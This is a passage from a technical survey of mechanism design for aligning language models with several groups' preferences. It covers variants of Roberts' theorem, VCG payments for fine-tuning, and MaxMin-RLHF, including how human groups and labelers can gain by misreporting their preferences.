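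Roberts also stated the converse of his theorem, that every affine maximizer is implementable. Carbajal and colleagues found a counterexample involving ties, a problem Irit Rozenshtrum had noticed in a 1999 master's thesis. Suppose a rule always picks one of person 1's favourites and breaks ties by choosing whichever person 2 likes least. This rule maximises a weighted sum in which person 2 has zero weight. But if a and b are tied as person 1's favourites, person 2 can get the one they prefer by reporting the opposite preference, and no payment scheme removes this incentive for every valuation person 2 might hold.

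The corrected theorem replaces affine maximizers with *lexicographic affine maximizers*. When people with zero weight break a tie, the tie-breaking rule must itself be implementable. If two alternatives can win the tie, this rule must be a cutoff rule, and if three or more can, it must be another lexicographic affine maximizer. The correction makes no difference if everyone has positive weight.

### Rewards with a minimum and a maximum

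Alignment researchers usually assume that rewards lie within fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. Roberts' theorem assumes that people's values have no such limits, and Mishra and Sen present an example by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu in which limits make it possible to implement a rule that is not an affine maximizer.

Two people assign values strictly between 0 and 1 to a, b and c. The rule picks the option with the highest total value, after subtracting 1.5 from a's total, unless person 1 prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and person 2 prefers b to c by at least 0.5. In that case, c wins. For example, if person 1 values b at 0.2 and c at 0.8, and person 2 values b at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the rule picks c even though b has the higher total, 1.1 against 0.9. In effect, person 2's preference for b over c counts for at most 0.5. Payments can make this rule strategyproof, even though fixed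 weights cannot create such a cap.

The cap works because people's values are limited. It takes effect only when person 2 values b at more than 0.5, and a then cannot overcome its penalty of 1.5. Only b and c can still win, and many rules are implementable with two alternatives. If people could value a at 10, a could win again and the proof of Roberts' theorem would work.

Mishra and Sen recover the weighted sum by adding *neutrality*, which requires the rule to treat all alternatives alike, so that relabelling them only relabels the outcome. Each person's values for the alternatives can be any combination of numbers from that person's open interval, such as the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. If there are at least three alternatives, a neutral rule on this domain is implementable exactly when it maximises a weighted sum with no bonuses. If the rule must also treat all people alike, it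 must maximise the unweighted sum.

This version excludes max-min and Nash welfare on bounded rewards, since both are neutral, meaning they treat alternatives alike, and neither is a weighted sum. Mishra and Sen show that a neutral implementable rule ranks alternatives by their lists of utilities alone, and that adding the same amount to one person's utility for two alternatives cannot change which of them ranks higher. Max-min and Nash welfare both break this condition. In the original two-person table, adding 9 to both of person 1's values switches both rules from b to a, because a then has the higher minimum (3 against 2) and the higher product (30 against 24). Dividing every number by 20 puts all the values between 0 and 1 without changing any of the choices.

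Neutrality is a reasonable condition for a developer comparing candidate models on equal terms. Ordinary RLHF violates it, because the KL penalty favours behaviour close to the starting model. The theorem also assumes that each person's values for different alternatives can vary independently. If developers rescale each person's rewards so that the highest is exactly 1, the value of one alternative limits the values of the others, and the theorem no longer applies directly.

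### Infinitely many alternatives

Roberts' theorem covers only finite sets of alternatives, so it does not cover dividing a budget, which can be done in infinitely many ways. If there are infinitely many alternatives and no limits on valuations, some valuations have no highest value, so a rule that maximises a score is not always defined. Carbajal and colleagues therefore restrict valuations while keeping enough variety for the proof to work.

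Every implementable rule that can choose three or more alternatives is a lexicographic affine maximizer if the preference domain satisfies two conditions, *elevation of pairs* and *flexibility*. Roughly, these require that a person can hold valuations that make any two or three alternatives stand out from the rest, with any differences in value among the ones that stand out. Close neighbours of those alternatives may also have high value, which allows valuations to be continuous.

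The set of all continuous valuations on a compact space satisfies both conditions. The possible divisions of a fixed budget form one such space. The set of smooth valuations on a smooth compact space also qualifies. Carbajal and colleagues apply the result to a regulator that divides pollution rights among firms. If the firms and other affected parties may value the whole allocation in any continuous way, every strategyproof rule with payments maximises a weighted sum of their valuations plus a bonus term, which can represent the damage from pollution.

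The conditions can also hold on a restricted finite domain. In another example, there are at least five public projects and each person is indifferent among at least two of them, as a commuter might be between two stadium plans that differ only in the number of seats. Roberts' theorem holds in full on this domain without assuming neutrality.

### When a dollar is not worth the same to everyone

All the results so far assume quasi-linear utility. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, study how much of Roberts' theorem holds without that assumption. They define a person's *willingness to pay* for an alternative as the price at which the person would be indifferent between buying that alternative and getting their least favourite for free.

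Ma and colleagues' version of the theorem holds for *parallel* utilities. A person has parallel utility if the extra amount they would pay for a over b stays the same whatever b costs, within the range of prices they would accept. The version also requires that the rule never pay people, and that no one who reports honestly end up worse off than if they got their least favourite alternative for free. If willingness to pay is otherwise unrestricted, the implementable rules are those that maximise a weighted sum of people's willingness to pay plus a bonus for each alternative.

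Willingness to pay replaces utility in this result, which matters when incomes differ. Suppose information about the Pell Grant gives a low-income student 6 units of utility, while other content gives a high-income student 3. If a dollar is worth 3 units to the low-income student and 1 unit to the high-income student, the first would pay $2 for the grant information and the second would pay $3 for the other content. An unweighted sum of willingness to pay therefore favours the high-income student, even though the grant information brings more utility. Fixed weights could correct this only if the designer knew in advance how much a dollar was worth to each student.

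Other departures from quasi-linearity are more damaging. A dollar may matter more to a student who has missed out on financial aid, so its value depends on the outcome. Suppose a student gets utility 10 − z from a and 8 − 2z from b at price z, and 0 from c when c is free. The student would pay up to 2 more for a than for b if b were free, but up to 5 more if b cost 3, so this utility is not parallel.

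Ma and colleagues prove that if the domain contains all quasi-linear utilities and even one that is not parallel, every deterministic rule that meets their other conditions is a *fixed-price dictatorship*. One person chooses their favourite alternative from a list with fixed prices, and nobody else has any influence. On slightly richer domains, such as one where each person's utility from each alternative can fall with price at either of two rates, the result holds even if the rule may pay people or leave them worse off.

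These results concern payments in money. Percentage fees on people's utilities lead to a separate analogue of Roberts' theorem, which bears on Nash welfare.

### Single numbers and private shares

Some domains are so restricted that many rules other than affine maximizers are implementable. In the simplest case, a single number describes each group's valuation, as in the earlier example where each group values only its own answer style. The rule that divides probability in proportion to the groups' reports is implementable there, but it is not an affine maximizer. With two groups, its outcome depends on the ratio of the reports, whereas an affine maximizer's outcome depends on a weighted difference between them. Carbajal and colleagues mention Myerson's revenue-maximising auction as a prominent example of an implementable rule that is not an affine maximizer.

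They also mention *dichotomous* domains, which Debasis Mishra and Souvik Roy have studied. In these domains, each person finds some alternatives acceptable, values all of those equally and values the rest at zero. Roberts' theorem does not hold there, even though people can differ both in which alternatives they accept and in how much they value an acceptable one.

Roberts' theorem can also fail when people receive private shares and care only about their own. Carbajal and colleagues describe three people who may each receive one unit of a good. Each person's price is the sum of the other two people's values minus 10, and they get a unit if they value it at more than that price. If all three value a unit at 9, the price is 8 and everyone gets one. If all three value it at 11, the price is 12 and nobody gets one. The rule therefore switches from serving everyone to serving no one when everyone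 wants the good more. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, because nobody can affect their own price or cares who else gets a unit.

The proof of Roberts' theorem fails here because nobody can express a view about another person's share. In the example, person 1 can also deprive the others without giving anything up. If all three report 9 and person 1 then switches to 20, person 1 still gets a unit at a price of 8, but the price for each of the others rises to 19.

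Nath and Sen (2015), in *Affine Maximizers in Domains with Selfish Valuations*, assume *allocation non-bossiness*, which means that nobody can change another person's share without changing their own. They prove that if the space of allocations is rich enough and people have continuous preferences over their own shares, every strategyproof, onto rule that satisfies this condition is an affine maximizer. They also give an example where the theorem fails without non-bossiness.

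Rules that don't maximise a weighted sum of people's values can be useful even to a designer who wants to maximise total value. *Multi-unit auctions* studies auctions of identical items between two bidders. Exact efficiency requires the standard payments for maximising the sum, which can bring in little revenue and be too hard to compute, so Dobzinski and Nisan look for other strategyproof rules that are only approximately efficient.

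A model that behaves the same way towards everyone is not a private good, since each person cares about the one behaviour they all get. Personalised models are closer to private goods, because each group has its own version and competes with the others for training resources.

### Rewards that are linear in features

Wojtowicz and colleagues, like many others who model alignment, assume that a person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. Each person has a private weight for each feature and values an alternative at the weighted sum of its features. With d features, a person's d weights determine the value they assign to every alternative, however many there are.

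Suppose the features are helpfulness and brevity, and three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third answer is always worth the average of the other two, so nobody can prefer it to both. Valuations of three alternatives normally fill a three-dimensional space, but these valuations lie on a plane. The proof of Roberts' theorem relies on reports that raise the value of one alternative relative to all the others, and no report can do this for the third answer.

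The theorem can still apply when there are few alternatives and many features. If people may hold any feature weights and the alternatives' feature lists are linearly independent, people can assign any values to the alternatives. Linear independence requires at least as many features as alternatives. When a developer chooses among four candidate models that differ along hundreds of features, the models' feature lists will usually be linearly independent. When training can end at any policy, there are far more alternatives than features, so the theorem does not apply.

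In that case even the theorem's conclusion can be false. Suppose a model can give answer a, b or c, or an equal mixture of any two, and people value a mixture at its average reward. There are six alternatives, but three numbers determine a valuation. Random dictatorship between two people chooses their shared favourite if they agree and an equal mixture of their favourites if they do not. It is strategyproof without payments and can produce all six alternatives. It is not an affine maximizer, because it ignores how strongly people feel. If person 1 slightly prefers a and person 2 prefers b, an affine maximizer that gives person 2 any weight would switch from the mixture to b once person 2's preference became strong enough. With no weight on person 2, it would ignore person 2 except in ties.

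No known result describes all implementable rules for linear rewards in general. Carbajal and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the existing results for values linear in a person's private information were monotonicity tests, which do not specify what form the rules take. That still appears to be true when payments are available, while strategyproof rules without payments are a separate problem.

The closest result is in Mishra, Nath and Roy's *Separability and decomposition in mechanism design with transfers* (2018). They study decisions with several components, where a person's total value is the sum of their values for the option chosen in each component. For example, a developer might separately choose a model's tone, answer length and policy on medical advice. With four options for each, there are 64 possible models, but 12 numbers determine a person's valuation of all of them.

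They prove that if an implementable rule is *unanimous*, meaning that it follows everyone's wishes when they all agree, it maximises a weighted sum within each component. The weights may differ between components, so patients could have more influence on medical advice and less on tone. A single affine maximizer must give each person the same weight in every component. The result cannot extend to components with only two options, because majority vote is unanimous and implementable there but does not maximise a weighted sum.

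General feature models lack this separable structure, because one change to a policy can affect many features. For these models, a designer has to test each objective individually, for example with Archer and Kleinberg's symmetry condition for smooth rules. The sum of rewards minus a KL penalty satisfies this condition, but other objectives may too.

### If honesty only has to be best on average

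Roberts' theorem requires honesty to be optimal whatever the others report. *Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires only that honesty maximise a person's expected utility, given their beliefs about other people's valuations and assuming that the others are honest. Holmstrom (2016) notes in *Lecture Slides* that any rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy also satisfies this weaker condition.

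The monotonicity tests then apply to averages, so more rules pass. Suppose two people each value b above a by either 1 or 2, with equal probability and independently of each other. The rule picks b if their reports match and a if they differ. Whatever person 1 reports, the chance of b is one half, so person 1 gains nothing by lying. But no payments could make honesty a dominant strategy, because if person 2 reports 1, raising person 1's report from 1 to 2 moves the outcome from b to a, which violates weak monotonicity.

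The example also depends heavily on what people believe about each other's reports. If person 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that person 2 will report 1, reporting 1 gives a 60% chance of b and reporting 2 gives 40%. The person who wants b more is then less likely to get it, and no payments can make honesty optimal even on average.

Max-min and Nash welfare still violate the condition in the two-person example after averaging over person 2's values. When person 2's values are (3, 2), both rules wrongly switch from b to a as person 1's values rise from (1, 3) to (10, 13), and neither rule switches from a to b for any values of person 2. The average chance of b therefore falls as long as person 1 thinks (3, 2) is possible. Max-min also still violates the condition in the sharing example, because a group's share falls as its own report rises, whatever the other group reports.

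A designer can still pursue these objectives as far as the honesty constraints allow. In *Understanding Incentives*, Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg reduce the problem of truthfully maximising any objective to one without strategic reporting. In the new problem, the designer maximises the original objective plus *virtual welfare*, which is the sum of people's values after a transformation that accounts for their incentives. An algorithm that approximately solves this problem yields a procedure that achieves the same approximation for the original one.

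The thesis *Algorithms for Strategic Agents* applies this framework to assigning jobs to machines that differ in how quickly they can do each one. The usual aim is for the last machine to finish as early as possible, which resembles max-min because only the worst result counts. The thesis gives an efficient procedure that comes within a factor of two of the best result achievable under Bayesian honesty, the same guarantee as the best known efficient algorithm when every machine's speeds are known.

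These methods assume that the probability distribution of people's valuations is known. An AI developer could try to estimate it from earlier feedback, but if people misreported in that feedback, the estimate would be distorted too.

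## The weighted sum of rewards, with payments

By Roberts' theorem, weighted sums are the main objectives that payments can make strategyproof. The standard way to do this is with *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payments, which combine ideas that William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published between 1961 and 1973. Each person pays for the loss their participation causes everyone else.

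Each person pays the highest total value the others could get if the rule ignored that person, minus the total value the others get from the actual outcome. In the original two-person table, person 1 values a at 1 and b at 3, and person 2 values a at 3 and b at 2. The rule picks b because its sum is 5, compared with 4 for a. Without person 1, the rule would pick a, which is worth 3 to person 2. Person 2 gets only 2 from b, so person 1 pays 1. Without person 2, the rule would still pick b, so person 2 pays nothing.

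Person 1 nets 2 by reporting truthfully. The only change person 1 could cause by lying is to switch the outcome to a, and person 1 would then pay nothing but net only 1. Person 2 also nets 2 by reporting truthfully. If person 2 lied to switch the outcome to a, they would be charged the VCG payment of 2 from the earlier example, which makes the lie unprofitable.

The same reasoning works for any number of people. After paying, each person is left with their own value for the outcome plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount they cannot affect. They therefore want the rule to maximise their true value plus the others' reported value, and the rule does this if they report honestly.

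With a weighted sum, each person pays the weighted loss they cause others, divided by their own weight. If person 1 has weight 1 and person 2 has weight 3, option a has the highest weighted sum in the table. Person 1 loses 2, so person 2 pays 2/3. A group with a larger weight has more influence and pays less for each unit of harm it causes.

### A fine-tuning game

Sun and colleagues apply these payments to a provider that fine-tunes one language model for several groups. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, and it could lie about either. A group's valuation of a model is its size times the average reward of the model's outputs. The provider picks the model θ that maximises

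w₁v₁(θ) + … + wₙvₙ(θ) − D(θ),

where wᵢ is group i's reported size, vᵢ(θ) is its average reward and D(θ) measures how far θ has moved from the initial model. D is usually the KL divergence, but the analysis also covers other measures.

This rule is an affine maximizer whose alternatives are whole models, with −D(θ) as the fixed bonus for model θ. Each group reports its size, so the size is part of the group's valuation rather than a weight in the sense of Roberts' theorem. Every group's fixed weight is 1.

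Ordinary VCG payments leave out the bonus, so Sun and colleagues add it to the others' total. Each group then pays for the loss it causes the other groups plus any extra divergence it causes. They prove that under these payments, reporting both rewards and size honestly is a dominant strategy, no payment is negative, and an honest group's utility never falls below zero.

In a small example, the initial model gives answers a and b with equal probability. Group 1 has two members, who value a at 1 and b at 0, and group 2 has one member with the opposite values. The penalty is the KL divergence itself.

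| Group 1's reported size | Chance of a | Group 1's true value | Payment | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 73% | 1.462 | 0.462 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 95% | 1.905 | 1.075 | 0.830 |

Group 1 pays 1.075 after lying, of which 0.684 is for group 2's loss and 0.391 is for moving the model further from its starting point.

### Lying when the model is free

Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying about its rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that this is possible, whatever the other groups report, if the group's rewards are not all equal and the lowest is above zero. The group lowers its reported reward for its least favourite output and, if rewards must add up to 1, raises its reported reward for its favourite output by the same amount. The proof assumes that the final model gives every output a nonzero probability.

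If the lowest reward is already zero, the group has to exaggerate elsewhere. For this case, Sun and colleagues derive a quantity for each output that shows which way to exaggerate. With a KL penalty, it is proportional to the difference between the output's reward and the group's average reward under the final model. So the group should overstate rewards above that average and understate rewards below it. On a scale with a maximum of 1, this works if some output has a reward strictly between 0 and 1 that differs from the average. A group whose rewards are all 0 or 1 can exaggerate only its size.

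### How much freedom the provider has

The provider has little choice about what to charge. With a KL penalty, any two payment schemes that make honesty a dominant strategy differ, for each group, only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect. When sizes are public, this follows from a standard result, because the possible reward models form a connected set. When sizes are private, the possible reports do not form a connected set, because sizes are whole numbers. Sun and colleagues handle this case by considering a group that values every output equally. Such a group has no effect on the model whatever size it reports, so its payment must be the same for every size, and this determines how the payments for different sizes are related.

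It follows that if payments are never negative, they cannot be lower than the VCG payments. If honest groups must never end up with negative utility, then in some situations the payments can exceed the VCG payments by only a negligible amount. These limits matter because Sun and colleagues present the payments as a way to share the cost of training, but the formula does not include that cost. Groups that want nearly the same thing would pay little, however expensive the model was. The provider could add a fixed fee, but some honest groups might then regret taking part.

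Errors in the reward models weaken the guarantee gradually. If the reward model the provider uses differs from the reported one by at most ε on every output, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by lying. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.05, a group of 10 could gain up to 1, while the most it could get from any model is 10.

### Experiments with Llama 2

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on models built from Llama 2 7B. In one task, an assistant served a group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. In the other, a model summarised Reddit posts for a group that valued the summary's quality and another that valued its faithfulness. The groups' sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. One group lied, either by inflating its size or by exaggerating how much its rewards differed from the other group's. Bigger lies got the group a model it valued more, but after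 subtracting the payment, its utility was highest in every setting when it reported honestly.

They also simulated three groups of 4, 5 and 3 members, who valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively.

| Group 1's reported size | Value to group 1 | Group 1's utility after paying | Total value to all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest) | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
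| 8 | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

With payments, honest reporting does best, as expected, because the provider chose the best of a finite set of models and the theorem applies to that choice. The table's results without payments are more informative. Group 1 nearly quadruples its own value by tripling its reported size, which reduces the total by 42%.

A third test used 100,000 random cases with five groups and ten outputs. One group shifted some of its reported reward from its least favourite output to its favourite. Doubling the shift from 0.001 to 0.002 doubled the value the group gained before payments, but quadrupled its net loss after paying, from about 0.00001 to 0.00004. A group therefore loses very little by lying slightly. This helps if people are slightly unsure of their preferences, but a small outside incentive could be enough to bias their reports.

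Sun and colleagues leave open whether training rules based on Nash welfare or the worst-off group are implementable.

### Labelers who report probabilities

In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design payments for labelers who express their opinions as probabilities. A labeler who slightly prefers the first of two answers might report (0.6, 0.4). The system combines everyone's probabilities into one distribution and trains the model on it.

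The first rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one labeler's opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). The lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the combined opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If that labeler instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest values become 0.2 and 2/15, and the combined opinion matches the labeler's true opinion of (0.6, 0.4).

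To prevent this, Park and colleagues assume that a labeler's loss is the distance between their true opinion and the combined one. The rule picks the distribution with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, and each labeler pays for the extra distance they cause the others. This is VCG again, with negative distances as the values. For one version of the KL divergence, the rule takes the geometric mean of the labelers' probabilities. Other distances produce a family of rules, some close to the minimum rule in the example.

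Payments make a nearly egalitarian rule, one close to the minimum, strategyproof if labelers' dissatisfaction follows the distance that produces that rule. Each rule in the family needs its own distance, and the designer cannot choose how people feel about the outcome. The theorem does not show that honesty is optimal for labelers who measure their loss differently.

### Computing the payments

A provider with n groups needs n extra training runs, each leaving out one group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training. However, a group's report affects those checkpoints, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. Alternatively, the provider can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the incentive to be honest but may make some payments negative.

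Another difficulty is that training rarely finds the exact optimum. Under VCG, each group benefits when the total rises, so if training stops short of the best total, a group may gain by misreporting to steer training towards a better model. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, reject VCG for this reason. Their system, MOSAIC, maximises the same kind of sum, with advertisers in place of groups. It generates candidate replies to a user's question and picks one at random, favouring replies that advertisers value and that the original model would be likely to give. The payments are based on Rochet's 1987 result and calculated for the rule the system actually uses, so honesty is a dominant strategy however few candidates there are. With more candidates, the choice approaches the optimum. MOSAIC needs no fine-tuning, but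 it has to repeat the process for every question.

### Who would pay, and in what currency

Most recent work on payments for language models concerns advertisers, who already pay for influence. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), each advertiser whose ad appears pays for the loss its ad causes the others, and the most it can gain by misreporting is proportional to the errors in the platform's estimates. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) describes another truthful auction with a KL penalty, in which honest advertisers never do worse than if they had stayed out. In MOSAIC, users do not bid. Their interests count only through the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the platform sets the size of that penalty.

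Payments suit alignment best when a few organisations share a model. Sun and colleagues suggest departments of one company, or hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Such groups would be sharing the cost anyway, they are used to pricing what they need, and a few extra training runs may cost less than giving each group a separate model.

Annotators are harder to charge because they are normally paid for their work. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could charge them through taxes or AI companies could use negative payments. A company could also pay everyone a flat fee and deduct the VCG charge from it, which would leave the incentives unchanged because the fee doesn't depend on the report. But one annotator among thousands hardly affects the model, so the deductions would be tiny, and calculating them exactly would take a training run per annotator. Rawat mentions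 peer prediction, an older approach that pays people for subjective reports nobody can check, for example by rewarding answers that match other people's. It can reward careful answers, but an annotator with a large stake in the model may still prefer to lie. Paying for agreement also gives people with minority views a reason to hide them.

The payments work only if rewards are in the same units as money. Sun and colleagues put all groups' rewards on the same scale, which assumes that a point of reward is worth the same number of dollars to everyone. Suppose that in the earlier example, answer a is really worth 2 to each of group 1's two members. The group would then net 2.46 by reporting its true size and 2.74 by claiming to have four members. The provider would be treating reported sizes as counts of people when they actually measure willingness to pay.

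Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, try to infer monetary values from comparisons. In their example, an electricity grid pays households to change when they use power. Each household compares pairs of options, and the system uses the answers to estimate the household's costs and set the VCG payments. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many. However, the method infers how much a household cares from how consistently it chooses, and it assumes that the designer knows how to convert consistency into money. That assumption is more plausible for electricity use than for a chatbot's answers about religion.

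Even a correct conversion favours people with more money. In the earlier Pell Grant example, where the low-income student would pay $2 and the high-income student $3, VCG picks the content the high-income student prefers and charges that student $2.

### Where the money goes

That $2 would exactly compensate the low-income student, but if the provider passed it on, the student could claim that the grant information was worth $2.90 and receive $2.90 instead. A rebate avoids giving the recipient a reason to misreport only if it does not depend on the recipient's own report, and rebates of this kind usually leave some money undistributed.

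With many people, the leftover can become a small share of the total. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) studies a group deciding whether to build a shared project such as a bridge. The ideal rebate depends on everyone's reports, so the mechanism replaces the recipient's report with one drawn from the others. It then estimates the resulting error in the same way, then the error of that estimate, and so on. As the group grows, the share of the best possible total utility that people are guaranteed to keep approaches 100%, compared with 50% under the best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values. But the shortfall shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/log log n, where n is the number of people. For a billion people, log log n is only about 3. The result also covers only yes-or-no decisions and does not ensure that everyone is better off taking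 part.

Deficits arise when people can insist on keeping what they have. Suppose an update to a model is worth 3 to person 1 and −2 to person 2. The sum favours the update, and would do so for any loss to person 2 below 3. Person 2 must get the same compensation whichever of these losses they report, or they could gain by exaggerating. That compensation has to be 3 to cover all of them. By the same reasoning, person 1 pays only 2, the lowest value at which the update would go ahead, so the provider has to cover the remaining 1.

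Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1977 that this problem is general. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) describes their result as showing that no rule can always maximise the sum, make honesty a dominant strategy, leave everyone at least as well off as under the status quo and avoid a deficit. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem because their rewards are never negative and they compare each group's utility with zero, as if a group that stayed out had no model. If a group that stayed out could keep using the current model, the provider might have to subsidise the update.

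Nakamura asks how much a designer would need to know in advance to avoid the deficit. With two people, the designer needs upper and lower bounds on the total benefit, with the upper no more than twice the lower. In the example, where the total benefit is 1, a designer who knows that it lies between 0.75 and 1.5 can have person 1 pay 2.75 and person 2 receive 2.25, which leaves both better off and the designer with 0.5. With 100 people, the lower bound must be at least 99% of the upper one. To balance the budget exactly, the designer must know the total benefit exactly. This approach could help two firms negotiating over a shared model, but not a provider with thousands of users.

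Another option is to require only that honest reporting be each person's best choice on average. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that a payment scheme based on each person's expected effect on the others can then balance the budget, but it generally can't also make everyone willing to take part.

Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, balances the budget by leaving people uncertain about which payment rule will apply. In an auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, the highest bidder would normally pay 6 to the auctioneer. Instead, the auctioneer announces two rules and selects one only after the bids are in. Under the first rule, the winner pays 6 and the other two bidders receive 3 each; under the second, nobody pays. Neither rule leaves money over, and each bidder's worst case is the same as in the normal auction, so bidders who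 consider only the worst case have no reason to lie. But if the second bidder expects each rule to apply half the time, raising the bid from 6 to 8 increases the expected rebate from 1.5 to 2. Odahara therefore recommends the scheme mainly for one-off or changing situations, because people who repeat the same procedure can learn how often each rule applies.

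## The welfare of the worst-off group

VCG payments make honest reporting optimal when the objective is a weighted sum, but maximizing that sum can leave a small group with almost nothing if the other groups gain enough. The egalitarian (max-min) objective protects the worst-off group. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the main proposal for training a language model on this objective.

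### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Let R_u(π) be the average reward that group u gets from policy π. MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

min over groups u of R_u(π) − β·KL(π),

where β sets the size of the usual KL penalty.

Developers often do not know who belongs to which group, so the method can infer the groups from the labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each reward model to the labels from its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During training, the method repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

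In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and concise.

Larger tests used the model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating pairs of groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the second group's preferences with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times the size of the second, that accuracy fell to 42%. GPT-4 also judged, by each group's standards, how often each trained model's answers were better than the base model's.

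| Pair of groups | Minority: ordinary RLHF (10:1 data) | Minority: MaxMin-RLHF | Majority: ordinary RLHF (10:1 data) | Majority: MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 60.0% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 57.8% |

The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so a difference of a few points means little. But the minority gained at least 10 points in all three pairs, with no visible loss for the majority. The simulated annotators had no reason to lie.

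Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) later repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that the two groups approached parity under MaxMin-RLHF only once the minority share reached about 20%, because a smaller group supplies too few labels to train its own accurate reward model. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the max-min objective but uses everyone's labels to learn the features the groups share. It improved win rates by up to 20%.

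In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid some of the conflict by letting the model answer people differently depending on their groups. They measure a group's *distortion*, the average utility it could get from the best single mix of answers divided by the average utility it actually gets. In an experiment based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gives everyone the same mix. Their guarantee covers every group at once, even if groups overlap, but it assumes people's comparisons reflect their true utilities.

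### Why understating pays

Max-min helps whichever group reports the least benefit, so a group can gain by understating its benefit. Suppose a model starts with an even mix of long, positive reviews and short, flat ones, and β is 0.2.

| | Long, positive | Short, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2, honest report | 0.6 | 1 |
| Group 2, understated report | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If group 2 is honest, max-min produces long reviews 71% of the time, which gives both groups an average reward of 0.71. If group 2 under-reports both of its rewards by 0.4, the share of long reviews falls to 43%. This raises group 2's true average reward to 0.83 and lowers group 1's to 0.43.

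Payments cannot fix this. Another group might really have the understated values. Both groups would prefer short reviews by 0.4, so they would rank the policies the same way at any prices. Because the rule assigns them different policies, the prices would have to leave both groups exactly indifferent between those policies. Even that would be impossible if group 2's honest value for long reviews were 0.59 instead of 0.6. Group 2 would then care slightly more than the other group about getting short reviews but would get fewer of them, which violates weak monotonicity.

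### Weights that depend on the reports

Max-min is closely related to the weighted sum. The lowest of several rewards equals the lowest weighted average of them, because the average is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest reward. MaxMin-RLHF therefore solves

max over π, min over w of w₁R₁(π) + … + wₙRₙ(π) − β·KL(π),

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. This expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, if the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. The minimax theorem then allows the maximum and the minimum to change places without changing the result. It follows that for any set of reports there are weights w* for which the max-min policy also maximises the weighted sum minus the penalty.

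One can find w* by computing the best achievable score for each set of weights and choosing the weights that make this score lowest. The calculation uses every group's reported rewards, so w* depends on the reports, whereas the weights of an affine maximizer are fixed.

In the film-review example, group 2's weight rises from 58% when it reports honestly to 76% when it understates. MaxMin-RLHF never calculates these weights explicitly, but its policy updates have a similar effect because a group that often has the lowest reward receives more of them.

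A developer could estimate the weights from earlier data and then fix them. With weights of 42% and 58%, honest reports would still lead to long reviews 71% of the time. Lowering both of group 2's numbers by the same amount would no longer change the policy, because a fixed weighted sum depends only on the differences between a group's rewards. VCG payments could then make honest reporting optimal. But the resulting policy would be the max-min policy only if the groups' true rewards matched the earlier estimates. A group that expected its data to be used to set future weights would also have a reason to distort that data.

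### What comparison labels can understate

Annotators who only compare answers cannot lower all their rewards at once, because their labels only give information about differences between rewards. A group's reward model fits the labels equally well if the developer adds a constant to every reward, but the constant can change which group has the lowest reward. Which group counts as worst off therefore depends partly on how the developer sets the zero point of each reward model.

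However, labels can make a preference look weaker than it is. Mukherjee and colleagues prove in their model that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose reward model leads to the most varied answers, which happens when its learned preferences between answers are weak. In the standard comparison model, a group that picks its favourite style over another 98% of the time has a reward gap of about 4. If its annotators picked that style only 73% of the time, the gap would be about 1. In the earlier sharing example, with every group's lowest reward set to zero, that change would raise the group's share from 20% to 50%. Kleine Buening and colleagues confirm that labelers can manipulate existing pluralistic methods of this kind.

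### No guarantee for the worst-off person

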